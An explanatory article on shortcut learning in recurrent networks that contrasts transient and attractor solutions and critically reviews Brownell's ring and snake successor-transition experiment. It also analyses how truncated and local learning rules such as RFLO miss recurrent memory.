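# Shortcut learning in recurrent networks: when training finds associations instead of robust dynamics

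## What is a shortcut in a recurrent network?

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information between steps in its hidden state, a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current input, and a readout, usually a weighted sum of the units' activities, turns the new state into an output. Engineers have used recurrent networks for speech and text. Neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits, often on short-term memory tasks in which the output must match a colour or direction that was shown earlier but is no longer in the input.

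Training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs match a set of targets. Many different settings of the weights can usually achieve this, and they may work in different ways. If the task is to reproduce a signal after a delay, one network may hold the signal in a stable state, while another lets it fade and then, at the right moment, amplifies what is left. Both score about equally well at the delay used in training. The fading version is a shortcut, meaning a solution that scores well under the training conditions but fails when conditions change in ways the intended solution would handle. This usage follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which is mostly about image classifiers. Brownell (2026) makes the boldest claim about recurrent networks, suggesting in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in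 Continuous Attractor Networks* that shortcuts are "the default outcome of local learning".

### How training changes the weights

A recurrent network follows the rule h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where h(t) is the hidden state at step t and x(t) is the input. The function F and its weights are the same at every step. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from their targets, for instance as the squared difference summed over time. For each weight, the gradient gives how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

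This is hard in a recurrent network because each weight acts at every step, and its effect at step 3 may matter to an error at step 40. Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduce the problem to one quantity, the influence of a weight's use at time s on the loss at time t. The full gradient is the sum of these influences over all pairs of times with s ≤ t. Neuroscientists call the task of finding these influences temporal credit assignment.

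Backpropagation through time (BPTT), the standard training method, computes the sum exactly. It "unrolls" the network, treating each time step as one layer of a deep network whose layers all share the same weights, and passes the errors back from the last step to the first. The computation required grows with the length of the sequence, so practitioners often use a truncated gradient, which leaves out any influence reaching back more than a set number of steps. With a limit of ten steps, the gradient omits the effect of a weight's use at step 3 on the error at step 40.

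A synapse in a brain could hardly carry out either of the exact training methods. BPTT runs backwards in time. Real-time recurrent learning, the classic exact method that runs forwards, needs information about every other weight in the network to change a single one, as Murray (2019) points out in *Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback*. A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection: the activity of the two units it joins and, in some rules, an error signal broadcast to the whole network. Murray's rule, random feedback local online learning (RFLO), approximates the exact gradient in two ways. It drops the non-local part, and it sends the output error back through fixed random weights instead of a matching copy of the readout weights. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of how active the sending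 unit has been and how responsive the receiving unit was at the time. The trace reaches back about one time constant, roughly the time a unit's activity takes to die away by itself. The weight change is the trace multiplied by the error signal arriving at the receiving unit.

### Attractors and transients

A network's hidden state can be pictured as the position of a ball rolling on a landscape. The landscape represents the network's dynamics, the rule that moves the state from one step to the next. In a bowl, the ball returns to the bottom after any small push. The bottom is an attractor, which Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A landscape with several bowls can store one of several items, depending on which bowl the ball is in. Small pushes don't change the stored item,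 but a push that sends the ball over the rim into another bowl replaces it with a different one.

A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface of stable states, and it can hold a continuous quantity such as a direction. It is like a long trough with a level floor, where a ball pushed up the side rolls back down but a ball pushed along the floor stays where the push leaves it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition with the same two parts: every state on the attractor is a fixed point, and the dynamics pull the state back towards the attractor but are neutral along it. Noise therefore causes lasting errors only along the attractor. For a network of N units with a K-dimensional continuous attractor, Khona and Fiete give the variance of the resulting drift after time T as proportional to KT/N, so even large networks drift,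 though slowly.

A transient is activity that passes through the required output without settling there, like a ball rolling down a slope past a mark. A photograph taken as the ball crosses the mark looks the same as one of a ball at rest there, so telling them apart requires watching the ball for longer without touching it. The equivalent for a network is a free run, a period in which the network runs on its own recurrent activity after the input has ended. Brownell distinguishes "correct outputs" from "correct dynamics". A score taken at one moment measures only the outputs, and many different dynamics can produce the same score.

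Both sorts of dynamics occur in trained networks, even on a single memory task. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* describes networks that hold each memory at a fixed point, with steady activity throughout the delay, and others whose state moves slowly along a path while the activity of individual units rises and falls.

### A fading trace with the right answer

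The smallest example has one unit. At each step the unit keeps a fraction a of its activity. An input of 1 arrives at step 0, and the output must equal 1 five steps later.

With a = 0.8, the activity left after five steps is 0.8⁵ = 0.328. A readout that multiplies this by 3.05 gives an output of 1 and zero loss, even though the unit has not sustained a state. This is an associative solution, a shortcut that maps a cue, or its fading trace, directly to the required output. Training can reach it by adjusting the readout alone. Such solutions are common enough in simulations that Prince, Eyono and colleagues (2021), in *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks*, doubt whether typical laboratory tasks require deep credit assignment: fixed recurrent dynamics with a trained readout can account for performance on several associative learning tasks.

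With a = 1, the unit keeps its full value from step to step, the readout multiplies by 1, and the loss is again zero. The two units are indistinguishable on training data that always use a five-step delay.

When tested at ten steps, the persistent unit still outputs 1. The decaying unit has 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 of its activity left, which the same readout turns into 0.328, about a third of the right answer. This is an out-of-distribution test because it uses a condition absent from training.

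Something similar happens in networks of realistic size. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained networks of 200 units with BPTT-style gradient descent on a task with two coloured items, a cue to one of them, and a delay before the report. Networks trained on a single fixed delay had a mean error of 16.4 degrees around the colour wheel. On two sets of new delays, the error rose to 87 and 81 degrees, where random guessing would give 90. Networks trained on varying delays started at 7.7 degrees and rose only to 36.5 for new delays inside the training range and, oddly, 18.6 for delays outside it. Noise levels and stopping rules differed between the groups, so the starting errors are not comparable, but the error in the fixed-delay group rose too much for that to matter much. In both groups, decoders trained on the activity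 at one moment of the delay still worked above chance at other moments, so part of the memory was stable. The fixed-delay networks were therefore not necessarily amplifying a fading trace, and the failure may lie in how they timed or read out the memory.

The other obvious change to try is adding noise. Suppose an independent random disturbance of variance s reaches the unit at each of the five steps. In the persistent unit the disturbances add up, and the output variance is 5s. In the decaying unit the earlier disturbances fade along with the signal, so the variance inside the unit is s(1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁶ + 0.8⁸), or about 2.5s. But the readout multiplies both the signal and the noise by 3.05, which multiplies the variance by about 9.3. The shortcut's output variance is therefore about 23s, more than four times that of the persistent unit.

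However, that result depends on where the amplification is applied. If the factor of 3.05 is applied at the input instead of the readout, the unit starts at 3.05 and decays to 1 by step 5. The output variance is then 2.5s, half that of the persistent unit, but activity during the delay is much higher.

| Unit | Output at step 5 | Output at step 10 | Output variance at step 5 | Squared activity summed over steps 1–5 |
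|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, amplified at the readout | 1 | 0.328 | 23s | 1.6 |
| a = 0.8, amplified at the input | 1 | 0.328 | 2.5s | 14.8 |
| a = 1, no amplification | 1 | 1 | 5s | 5 |

Qian and Pehlevan (2026) derive the general form of this trade-off in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. They use the same task in continuous time, where a linear network receives a pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ, with no constraint on the output at any other moment. Let E_x be the total squared activity per unit of input, and E_q the output's total sensitivity to disturbances of the state. They prove that E_x · E_q ≥ τ², so halving the activity doubles the lower bound on noise sensitivity. In the single unit, this trade-off arises because the size of the signal at each step, multiplied by the effect that a disturbance at that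 step has on the final output, is exactly 1, so a smaller signal means a larger effect. Over the five steps of the example, the bound is 5² = 25. The product E_x · E_q is exactly 25 for the persistent unit and about 37 for both decaying units.

So the decaying unit fails at the longer delay in both versions, but it fails under noise only in the version with the large readout. Qian and Pehlevan fix the length of the readout vector in their analysis for a related reason. Without that restriction, a tiny input and a huge readout could make the activity arbitrarily small.

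### How persistent is persistent?

The persistent unit also has a weakness, because a must equal 1. A unit's activity decays on its own, so the unit holds a value only if feedback through its recurrent connections replaces what it loses. With slightly too little feedback, say a = 0.99, 95% of the signal remains after five steps, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. With slightly too much, say a = 1.01, the signal grows by a factor of 2.7 over a hundred steps. A well-studied example is the brain circuit that holds the eyes still. A brief command moves the eyes, and sustained activity then keeps them in place. Khona and Fiete report that drugs that weaken the feedback in this circuit make it leaky, which resembles the effect of lowering a here.

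Continuous attractors in larger networks are just as delicate. When Ságodi and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron ring attractor, the continuous ring of fixed points broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated ones. Strictly speaking, then, almost no real network has a continuous attractor. But Ságodi and colleagues also show that after a small enough change, a surface of the same shape survives close to the old one, still attracts nearby states, and carries only a slow drift. They conclude that such a network can still work as a memory, which is a more useful view than dismissing every trained memory as a shortcut because it would fail after a long enough delay. If the drift takes a thousand seconds and the task takes ten, the difference has no practical effect. Similarly, a unit with a = 0.99 is a good memory over ten steps but a poor one over a hundred.

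### Robust to what?

For the same reason, "robust" means little without a named change, such as a longer delay, noise of a stated kind at a stated place, or a longer sequence. A solution can work under one of these changes and fail under another. Suppose the two units from the example receive a second input of 1 twenty steps after the first, with no reset in between, and their outputs are read five steps after the second input. The decaying unit with the large readout outputs 1.01, because almost nothing of the first input remains, while the persistent unit outputs 2. If the task is to report the latest input, the decaying unit is now the better solution, and the persistent unit could keep a = 1 only with some added way of clearing its state. Geirhos and colleagues write of shortcuts in general that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

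A transient, likewise, is a fault only if the task requires persistence. When the report time is fixed and known, holding the signal steady during and after the delay wastes activity. Qian and Pehlevan find that the networks with the lowest activity pass the signal along something like a chain of units, amplifying it so that it peaks at the readout time. In a chain of N units, the activity required can fall roughly as τ/N, so a long enough chain makes it arbitrarily small. These networks are also the most sensitive to noise, as the bound requires. In nonlinear networks with a strong enough penalty on activity, the stable fixed points disappear.

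Some tasks rule out the steady solution. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to keep their output at 0 during a delay and then switch it to 1, with no input to mark when to switch. Constant activity in one group of units cannot do this, because the state has to change for the output to change. Training produced two solutions. In some networks, the state drifted slowly past a line of near-fixed points; in others, it followed a limit cycle, a closed loop that repeats indefinitely. Both gave equivalent results during the trial. When the networks ran freely afterwards, the drifting ones settled into constant activity and the cycling ones kept repeating the whole sequence. Neither solution is a shortcut on the task as set, because the task did not specify what should happen after the response. If the response had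 to occur only once, the repetition would be an error, and a test that stopped at the end of the trial would miss it.

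## What did the experiment behind the claim find?

Head-direction cells act as a compass in the brains of flies and rodents. In the usual model, the cells form a ring, and a patch of active cells among quiet ones, called a bump, marks the animal's heading. When the animal turns, a signal carrying its angular velocity pushes the bump round the ring. The claim about shortcuts comes from networks that Brownell, an independent researcher, trained without that signal. They had to move the bump by themselves, one position at a time, and then hold it at the new position.

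### Ten digits on a ring and a snake

Brownell's units are leaky, like the decaying unit in the earlier example, but nearby units excite one another while inhibition suppresses the rest, so a bump of activity can sustain itself. Ten positions stand for the digits 0 to 9. From any digit x, the network has to move to x + 1 modulo 10, so 9 leads back to 0.

The units have one of two layouts. In the ring, they form a closed loop, so 0 lies next to 9. In the "snake", they lie along a line that folds back and forth across a plane. Most neighbouring digits are still close together, but the folds interrupt the path, and 9 does not wrap around to 0.

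Training had up to three phases. In phase A, the network learned to answer each digit cue with a bump at that digit's position, and Brownell ended the phase once the readout was right for all ten digits. The activity pattern for each digit became its prototype, a reference for later scoring. In phase B, which some networks skipped, the network practised moving through the digits in counting order. Phase C trained the successor step, in which recurrent connections push the activity from each digit towards the next and the network must then hold the new digit in a free run.

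By the start of phase C, every network could produce ten distinct states from a cue. These states may not be the stable attractors Brownell describes, because the criterion for ending phase A was readout accuracy, which a slowly fading bump could also satisfy.

Half of the reported runs also had a gate loosely modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions. The gate could delay or block a transition to give the bump time to settle.

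### Two ways of scoring the same step

Networks of this kind work only within certain ranges of inhibition, firing threshold, leak, weight size and learning rate. Brownell wrote a search program to find good values. It dropped unstable candidates after a few trials, gave the rest more trials, and ranked them by accuracy, with penalties for networks that collapsed or fell silent. Brownell then used the best values for full training runs, with and without the counting practice.

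The search ran under two scoring regimes. In the short regime, each trial had a 40-step transition period and a 10-step free-run tail. The score was an average over the whole trial, so an early burst of activity counted. In the long regime, the transition period lasted 120 steps and the tail lasted 30. Brownell excluded the first 8 steps and scored only the late part of the trial, after the outside drive had died away. The score also included a reward for sustaining the new state.

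Scoring only a late window matters more than lengthening the trial. Suppose a bump appears at the correct new digit at full strength and keeps 80% of its activity at each step, while every other position stays at zero. Over the 50 steps of a short trial, its average strength is 0.10. This is still the strongest activity in the network, so a scorer that picks the most active position marks the answer as correct. Stretching the trial to 150 steps lowers the average to 0.033, but the answer still counts as correct because the other positions average zero. By step 120, the bump has shrunk to about two trillionths of its starting strength. If scoring began there, the answer would fail in any network with even slight noise.

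Brownell makes the same point, that a longer horizon is not enough unless the scoring also excludes the early transient. No reported run combines 120 steps with whole-trial averaging, so the point is supported by argument rather than a measured comparison. The argument is still good, and it applies to any memory experiment that averages a score over a trial.

### Where the snake failed

The accuracies in phase C were:

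| Layout | Gate | Counting practice | Short regime | Long regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | No | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ring | No | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Snake | No | Yes | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Snake | No | No | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Ring | Yes | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ring | Yes | No | 1.000 | 0.365 |
| Snake | Yes | Yes | 0.960 | 0.880 |
| Snake | Yes | No | 0.280 | 0.720 |

Without the gate, only the snake did worse in the long regime. Its errors clustered where the layout is discontinuous, especially at the step from 9 to 0. If the test covered the ten steps equally often, a network that always missed this step and no others would score 0.90. The snake's score of 0.880 is about what it would get by always missing this step and averaging 0.98 on the other nine. On that reading, it held its new state after nearly every other step, so it did not have a general failure to learn lasting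 states.

Brownell calls the failure a geometric limit and argues that connections learned locally cannot bridge the gap. But the snake with counting practice scored 1.000 in the short regime, so activity did get from 9 to 0, at least briefly. The network did not hold it there with the settings chosen for the long regime. One possible reason is that a unit at the end of a line has neighbours on only one side, so a bump there gets less support. Brownell does not test this separately.

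A different network with a local rule learned a wrap-around. Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, trained it on images of three handwritten digits in the repeating order 1, 2, 3. Their rule strengthens a connection when its two units are active together, and subtracts the part of that correlation the network already predicts. The network received no displacement signal. After training, the symmetric part of the weights (the part that is equal in both directions between two units) had a fixed point for each digit, and the rest of the weights moved the activity from one digit to the next. In a free run, the network cycled through the digits in order, including the step from 3 back to 1.

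Any unit in Spisak and Friston's network can connect to any other, so no digit sits at the end of a line. The snake's trouble with 9 to 0 therefore seems to come from its layout, not from local learning in general. Brownell allows for this possibility, suggesting that a few long-range connections might help but could also bring shortcuts back. Spisak and Friston's network doesn't fully solve Brownell's task, though, because it keeps cycling instead of moving to the next digit and staying there.

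The gate did not help. With counting practice, the snake scored 0.880 in the long regime with or without the gate. Brownell takes this as evidence that the snake's problem is not a lack of settling time. Without counting practice, the gated results are hard to interpret. The ring fell from 1.000 to 0.365, but the snake rose from 0.280 to 0.720 under what was meant to be the harder test. If short scoring simply inflated the scores of weak networks, the snake's score should have fallen. A more likely explanation is that the search happened to find poor values for some of these combinations, in which case the ring's 0.365 may also be weak evidence about shortcuts.

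Brownell also tried to teach the networks to step backwards, training some on all the +1 steps and then all the −1 steps, and others on a random mixture in which both were equally likely. None learned to move reliably in both directions, even on the ring. Bumps stayed in place or landed one digit off, and often one direction came to dominate while the other got worse. Brownell doesn't give accuracies for these failures, so it is hard to judge how severe they were.

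Brownell gives neither the number of trials nor the spread over training runs with different random seeds, so it is also hard to judge how much the accuracies would vary. They are all multiples of 0.005, as they would be with 200 trials each. With that many trials, the difference between 0.880 and 0.840 would be only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.035, which is weak evidence that counting practice helps the snake in the long regime. The fall from 1.000 to 0.880 is too large to be noise between trials, but another training run might still come out differently.

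### Did the ring take a shortcut?

Brownell reports that in the short regime the networks produced a brief spike of activity at the target position, which decayed once the drive stopped. Brownell calls this "impulse cheating". It is an associative solution, with the starting digit as the cue.

The ungated ring's accuracies are 1.000 in both regimes, with and without counting practice, so they are no evidence that it took the shortcut. That evidence has to come from Brownell's stability traces, which plot how closely the network's activity matches the target digit's prototype over the free run.

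Brownell does not report how quickly the match decays or how many trained networks behaved this way. The match is measured by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two activity patterns and ignores their overall size. A bump that faded by the same proportion at every unit would keep a similarity of 1 until it disappeared. A falling trace therefore means that the pattern has changed shape or that other activity has swamped it, but a flat trace does not by itself prove that the bump kept its strength. The search's penalty for silent networks presumably excludes the worst cases of fading.

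Brownell does not report a simple out-of-distribution test that would settle whether the ring network selected in the short regime had learned a shortcut. The test would score that network in the long regime with its weights and settings unchanged. A collapse in accuracy would show that it had learned a shortcut. If accuracy stayed near 1.000, scoring in the short regime had produced an attractor anyway, and the claim of a default would lose its best example. The network that scored 1.000 in the long regime came from a separate search, with settings chosen for that regime.

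### Learning or selection?

The separate searches create a larger problem for the claim. Brownell concludes that the learning rule, left to itself, finds shortcuts. But whether a bump can survive a free run depends largely on the inhibition, the threshold and the leak, which the search program set in this experiment. If it set a high leak in the short regime because nothing penalised that setting, the bumps would fade whatever the learning rule did, and the cause would be the selection of settings rather than learning.

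Brownell partly accepts this, writing that careless training and model selection both favour transient solutions. But if transients and attractors score equally, the score favours neither. If shortcuts are still the usual result, they must be more common among the candidates or easier to learn. Brownell argues that they take less effort to learn, because the network doesn't have to build the recurrent weights that would sustain a bump against noise. That may be true, but the experiment did not measure effort, either in weights or in activity.

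The search tested many candidate settings, so it could have measured the first possibility directly. The share of settings that passed the short test but failed the long one would have been an estimate of how often shortcuts arise, but Brownell reports only the winning settings.

The trial length, the scoring window, the treatment of early impulses, and the reward for sustained activity also changed between the regimes, along with the settings. Brownell could also require the training window to match the scoring window, so the training itself may have differed. The comparison supports the claim that stricter training and selection together produce rings with lasting states, but it does not show which of the changes was necessary.

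### Which kind of learning?

Brownell attributes the shortcuts to "local learning" in the abstract, but calls them "the default outcome of gradient descent on predictive tasks" in the results section and describes the method as "local Hebbian-style learning" in the discussion. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. In its plain form, it includes no measure of error on the task, so it does not descend the gradient of the prediction loss. Brownell's explanation, that the network settles on the simplest solution that satisfies the loss, makes sense only for a rule that responds to the loss. The preprint gives no update equation that would show which description is correct.

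Ring networks provide evidence against the claim if it is about gradient descent in general. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, took the wiring of the head-direction circuit from maps of four fly brains and used backpropagation to train networks to hold a heading after a brief cue. Training adjusted how strongly each neuron or cell type acted on the others, along with the input and output weights. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 steps. In 31 of these, the activity still lay on a ring 95 steps after the cue, and after a disturbance it returned to the ring at least five times faster than it drifted along the ring. The counterpart of a, the fraction of activity kept at each step in the one-unit example, had a median between 0.998 and 1.014 in every group of networks.

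So gradient descent found nearly perfect attractors without a search that screened out transients. The fly wiring probably made this easier but wasn't essential, since pilot networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring also held a heading, though on a distorted loop. The attractors were fragile. In the networks that Yad and Nabila tested, scaling all the weights up or down by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. The task was also easier than Brownell's in one respect, because the network only had to keep its state, not move it. The results suggest that gradient descent does not always default to the shortcut on a ring, but they leave open what it does when the network must also learn to move its state around the ring.

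Local rules can produce attractors too. Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, modelled the developing fly compass with 60 head-direction units, each with two compartments. Visual input, which gives the true heading during training, arrives in one compartment. Input from the rest of the network, including the velocity signal, arrives in the other. The change in a connection's weight is

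ΔW = η[f(Vₐ) − f(pV_d)]P

where f(Vₐ) is the unit's actual firing rate, f(pV_d) is the rate predicted from the network and velocity input alone, P is the signal arriving through the connection, η is the learning rate and p is a constant. All these quantities are available at the connection itself. The weights stop changing when the rest of the network can predict what vision would have produced.

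The network started from random weights and, after about 22 hours of simulated experience, could hold a bump at any of its positions. The bump did not drift during a three-minute test with the visual and velocity inputs off. The excitation between neighbouring units, which supports the bump, developed before the connections that move it, much like the order of Brownell's phases A and C. The network could also follow turns in both directions in darkness, which Brownell's networks never learned to do. Vafidis and colleagues gave it separate groups of units for left and right turns, so learning one direction did not have to overwrite the other.

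This network had both aids that Brownell removed, a velocity signal to move the bump and a visual signal showing where it should be. The visual signal lasted as long as the heading did, so a network whose activity was briefly correct and then faded would have kept producing errors. This lasting signal may matter as much as the learning rule. The result rules out the broadest reading of Brownell's claim, that local learning defaults to shortcuts in any recurrent network. It is compatible with the narrower claim in Brownell's discussion, that without a dedicated displacement signal, training is strongly biased towards transient solutions.

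### How firmly does Brownell make the claim?

In the preprint's abstract, Brownell writes that the results suggest shortcuts are the default. In the results section, Brownell states this as fact and adds that it is "not a rare failure mode". The abstract's wording is closer to what one small task can support. Elsewhere, Brownell calls the implications "deliberately modest" and notes that the experiments cover only small synthetic tasks on two hand-designed layouts. Brownell lists other learning rules, other kinds of noise, larger sets of states and sequences of several steps as untested, and points out that the same network and learning rules can produce lasting attractors when the scoring requires them.

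No one appears to have published a replication or a reply. Brownell's code repository, *Emergence and Limits of Successor Attractors*, contains a reference implementation, so it should be possible to identify the update rule and repeat the training with several random seeds. Running the short-regime ring through the long test would take little more work and would provide the most direct evidence on whether it had learned a shortcut.

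## Why might a local learning rule miss the recurrent solution?

Brownell's rule could be read as either local gradient descent or Hebbian learning, and both could produce activity that reaches the right state and then fades. Local gradient descent leaves out most of the effect that a weight has through the network's later activity, and the benefit of sustaining a state comes mainly through that effect. A plain Hebbian rule stores whichever patterns follow one another in training, so if each pattern is immediately followed by a different one, the rule stores the transitions but nothing that would sustain a pattern.

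### What local gradient rules leave out

Real-time recurrent learning, the exact method that runs forwards, keeps a table M(t) of how much each unit's current activity would change if each weight had been slightly different all along. It updates the table at every step:

M(t) = J(t)·M(t−1) + D(t)

D(t) is the direct effect of using the weights at step t. The Jacobian, J(t), describes how each unit's activity depends on every unit's activity one step earlier, so the product J(t)·M(t−1) carries forward the effects of all earlier uses. For n units the table has about n³ entries, and Marschall and colleagues show that many of the less demanding online rules are different ways of compressing it.

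In the leaky networks that Murray trained, each unit keeps a fraction 1−α of its activity at each step and takes the rest from its inputs. The Jacobian then has two parts:

J(t) = (1−α)·I + α·Φ(t)·W

Here I is the identity matrix, W holds the recurrent weights, and Φ(t) holds the responsiveness of each unit. The part (1−α)·I is the passive leak, through which a unit affects only itself. The part containing W is the influence that travels through recurrent connections. RFLO keeps the first part and drops the second. A one-step truncated gradient drops the whole product J(t)·M(t−1) and keeps only D(t). When α = 1, the leak term is zero, so the units have no passive memory and RFLO's eligibility trace also reduces to D(t). The two rules then differ only in how the error reaches the units.

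This omission causes the largest errors in networks with long memories. If α = 0.1 and a unit's self-connection exactly replaces what leaks away, a small change to its activity 20 steps ago is still there in full. RFLO's trace weights that change by 0.9²⁰, or 12%, because the trace decays as fast as the unit's activity would without recurrent connections. The gradient estimate is nearly right when recurrent connections are weak, and it gets worse as learning makes the memory longer.

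### Two units and one late error

A network of two units shows where this can lead. Unit a has a self-connection w, and unit b receives a's activity through a connection v:

a(t) = w·a(t−1) + x(t)

b(t) = v·a(t−1)

An input of 1 reaches a at step 0, and b must equal 1 at step 6, the only step with an error. With w = 0.8 and v = 1, the trace in a has decayed for five steps when b reads it, so b(6) = v·w⁵ = 0.328, as in the earlier example of a fading trace. The error is e = 0.328 − 1 = −0.672.

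Taking the loss as half the squared error, the exact gradients are

- for v: e·w⁵ = −0.22
- for w: e·5·v·w⁴ = −1.38

Both are negative, so gradient descent raises both weights, and it raises w about six times as fast.

The one-step gradient includes only the effect of using each weight at step 6. At that step v multiplies a(5), which gives −0.22 again, so the gradient for v is exact. Using w at step 6 affects a(6), but b(6) does not depend on a(6), so the gradient for w is zero. Training therefore raises v to 3.05 and leaves w at 0.8, which is the shortcut from the earlier example. This happens because the update has no term that could change w, not because of a preference for simple solutions.

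The result is different when the error falls directly on the unit that holds the memory. Suppose the readout is c·a(5), with the same input and target. The exact gradient for w sums over five uses of w and equals e·5·c·w⁴. The one-step gradient counts only the last use and equals e·c·w⁴. It has the right sign but is five times too small, or T times too small for a delay of T steps. If w were the only trainable weight, a larger learning rate would make up the difference. If the gain is also trainable, more of the error reduction comes from changing the gain than it would under the exact gradient.

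The table gives the weights at which training stops when the learning steps are very small. "Gain" means v in the two-unit network and c in the single unit.

| Gradient | w | Gain | Output after 5 steps of decay | Output after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Exact, either network | 0.993 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.97 |
| One-step, single unit | 0.974 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.87 |
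| One-step, two units | 0.8 | 3.05 | 1 | 0.33 |

The gradient for w is zero because of the extra connection between the memory and the error. Extending the truncation to two steps would include the use of w at step 5 and lead to the same weights as in the single unit. In larger networks, though, a memory may be several connections away from the output, and the gradient is then zero for any truncation shorter than that path.

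Training with the exact gradient does not guarantee persistence either. If v starts at 2 instead of 1, training stops at w = 0.87 and v = 2.01, and the output at the longer delay is only 0.50. Training ends when the error reaches zero, and with a high starting gain this happens before w has changed much.

Truncation can also reverse the sign of a gradient. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) gives an example with a row of 23 units. At every step, each unit keeps half its activity and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's, and a parameter θ is added to the ten leftmost units and subtracted from the other 13. The target for the leftmost unit is 1. That unit eventually settles at −6θ, so θ has to become negative. But the positive contributions come from nearby units and arrive first, so a truncated gradient gives them too much weight and pushes θ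 upwards. Training diverged with truncation at 10 steps and even at 100, although a signal needs only 23 steps to cross the row, and it converged at 200. Lowering the learning rate would not have helped, because the updates had the wrong sign.

### Random feedback reaches the memory, with a random sign

RFLO's random feedback reaches every unit directly, so in the two-unit network w does change. Suppose α = 1, the error reaches b through a weight of 1, and it reaches a through a weight r. The update to w is then proportional to −r·e·a(5), so its sign depends on the sign of r.

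With r = 1, both weights rise until training stops at w = 0.97 and v = 1.17. This network holds its state fairly well, and its output at the longer delay is 0.86. With r = −1, w falls as v rises. The output gets worse because losing persistence hurts it more than the extra gain helps. Eventually w approaches zero, no trace reaches b, and learning stalls.

Larger networks can avoid this problem by training their readout weights. Murray shows, for a linear network and on average, that these weights tend to line up with the feedback weights, and that the loss falls once they do. When Murray froze the readout weights to prevent this alignment, learning failed completely. With a trained readout, random feedback barely hurt performance. In a test on producing a periodic output, dropping the non-local term accounted for essentially all of the performance gap between RFLO and BPTT.

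The gap between RFLO and BPTT appeared only on longer tasks. In another of Murray's tests, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after the same interval. RFLO did about as well as BPTT for intervals up to 15 time constants and worse beyond that. This is consistent with RFLO's trace covering about one time constant, but it also shows that RFLO can train networks on delays much longer than its trace.

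### Learning to read a memory that is already there

Marschall and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019, before Brownell's experiment. When α = 1, RFLO makes the same update to W as ordinary backpropagation would in a network with one hidden layer, whose input is the previous hidden state and whose output is the current label. They used exact feedback instead of random feedback, which isolates the effect of the dropped term. They therefore suggest that RFLO trains a static predictor. The hidden state contains fading traces of earlier inputs even without training, and RFLO learns to read those traces better but not to retain them. Truncated BPTT can use such traces too. As Tallec and Ollivier note, it usually carries the hidden state from one segment to the next, so the state may contain usable information from before the truncation limit.

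Marschall and colleagues tested the idea on a task called Add, whose input is a stream of random zeros and ones. The target starts from 0.5, rises by 0.5 if the input six steps ago was 1, and falls by 0.25 if the input ten steps ago was 1. They ran untrained networks for 20,000 steps and used linear regression to measure how much information the hidden state contained about the target. This information jumped when each relevant input arrived, then decayed over the following steps.

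The information decayed most slowly when the starting weights formed an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without shrinking it, or a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. It decayed quickly when they formed a symmetric or diagonal matrix. Marschall and colleagues then used RFLO to train networks from each kind of starting matrix, and only those that started with orthogonal or Gaussian weights learned anything.

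RFLO seems to depend on memory that exists before training. A rule that could build memory during training should have made at least some progress from the other starting points. But the comparison covers only RFLO, and an exact method might also learn poorly from a starting point where the relevant information disappears within a few steps. The memory measurements were also taken only before training. Since W is both the hidden layer of the static predictor and the source of the recurrent dynamics, any change that improves the prediction also alters how long later traces last. Measuring the decay again after training would have shown whether RFLO lengthened it.

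A second result from the same experiments suggests that a small but consistent omission can be worse than large random errors. Unbiased online recurrent optimization (UORO) estimates the exact gradient with a lot of added noise. On the Add task, its updates were almost perpendicular to the exact ones (mean cosine similarity 0.043) and RFLO's were much better aligned, yet UORO learned the task better. Marschall and colleagues suggest that UORO's errors average out over many updates while RFLO's do not. Similarly, averaging the one-step gradient over more trials in the two-unit network would still give zero for w.

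Murray's results on the periodic task are harder to explain with a purely static predictor. The network had no input, so the readout could not use traces of past inputs, although random recurrent weights can generate activity of their own. Training the recurrent weights along with the readout did significantly better than training the readout alone. Unlike in the two-unit example, the target specified the output at every step, so RFLO always had a recent error to learn from.

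### A linear model in which truncation does little harm

*Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* (Williams, Payeur and Lajoie, 2026) gives the most complete mathematical comparison of the three methods. In its setup, a linear "student" network learns to reproduce the final output of a linear "teacher" that receives the same random input. The main assumption is that both networks split into matching, independent modes. Each mode has an input weight, an output weight and a self-connection w that sets how long the mode retains past input.

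Under this assumption, one-step truncation behaves much like BPTT. Both methods have the same resting points. The correct solutions are stable under both, and the only incorrect resting points, where the input and output weights are zero, are unstable. An independent mode is in effect a single self-connected unit read out directly, and for such a unit the one-step gradient has the right sign. The model does not cover the two-unit network, because that network's memory acts on the output through another unit.

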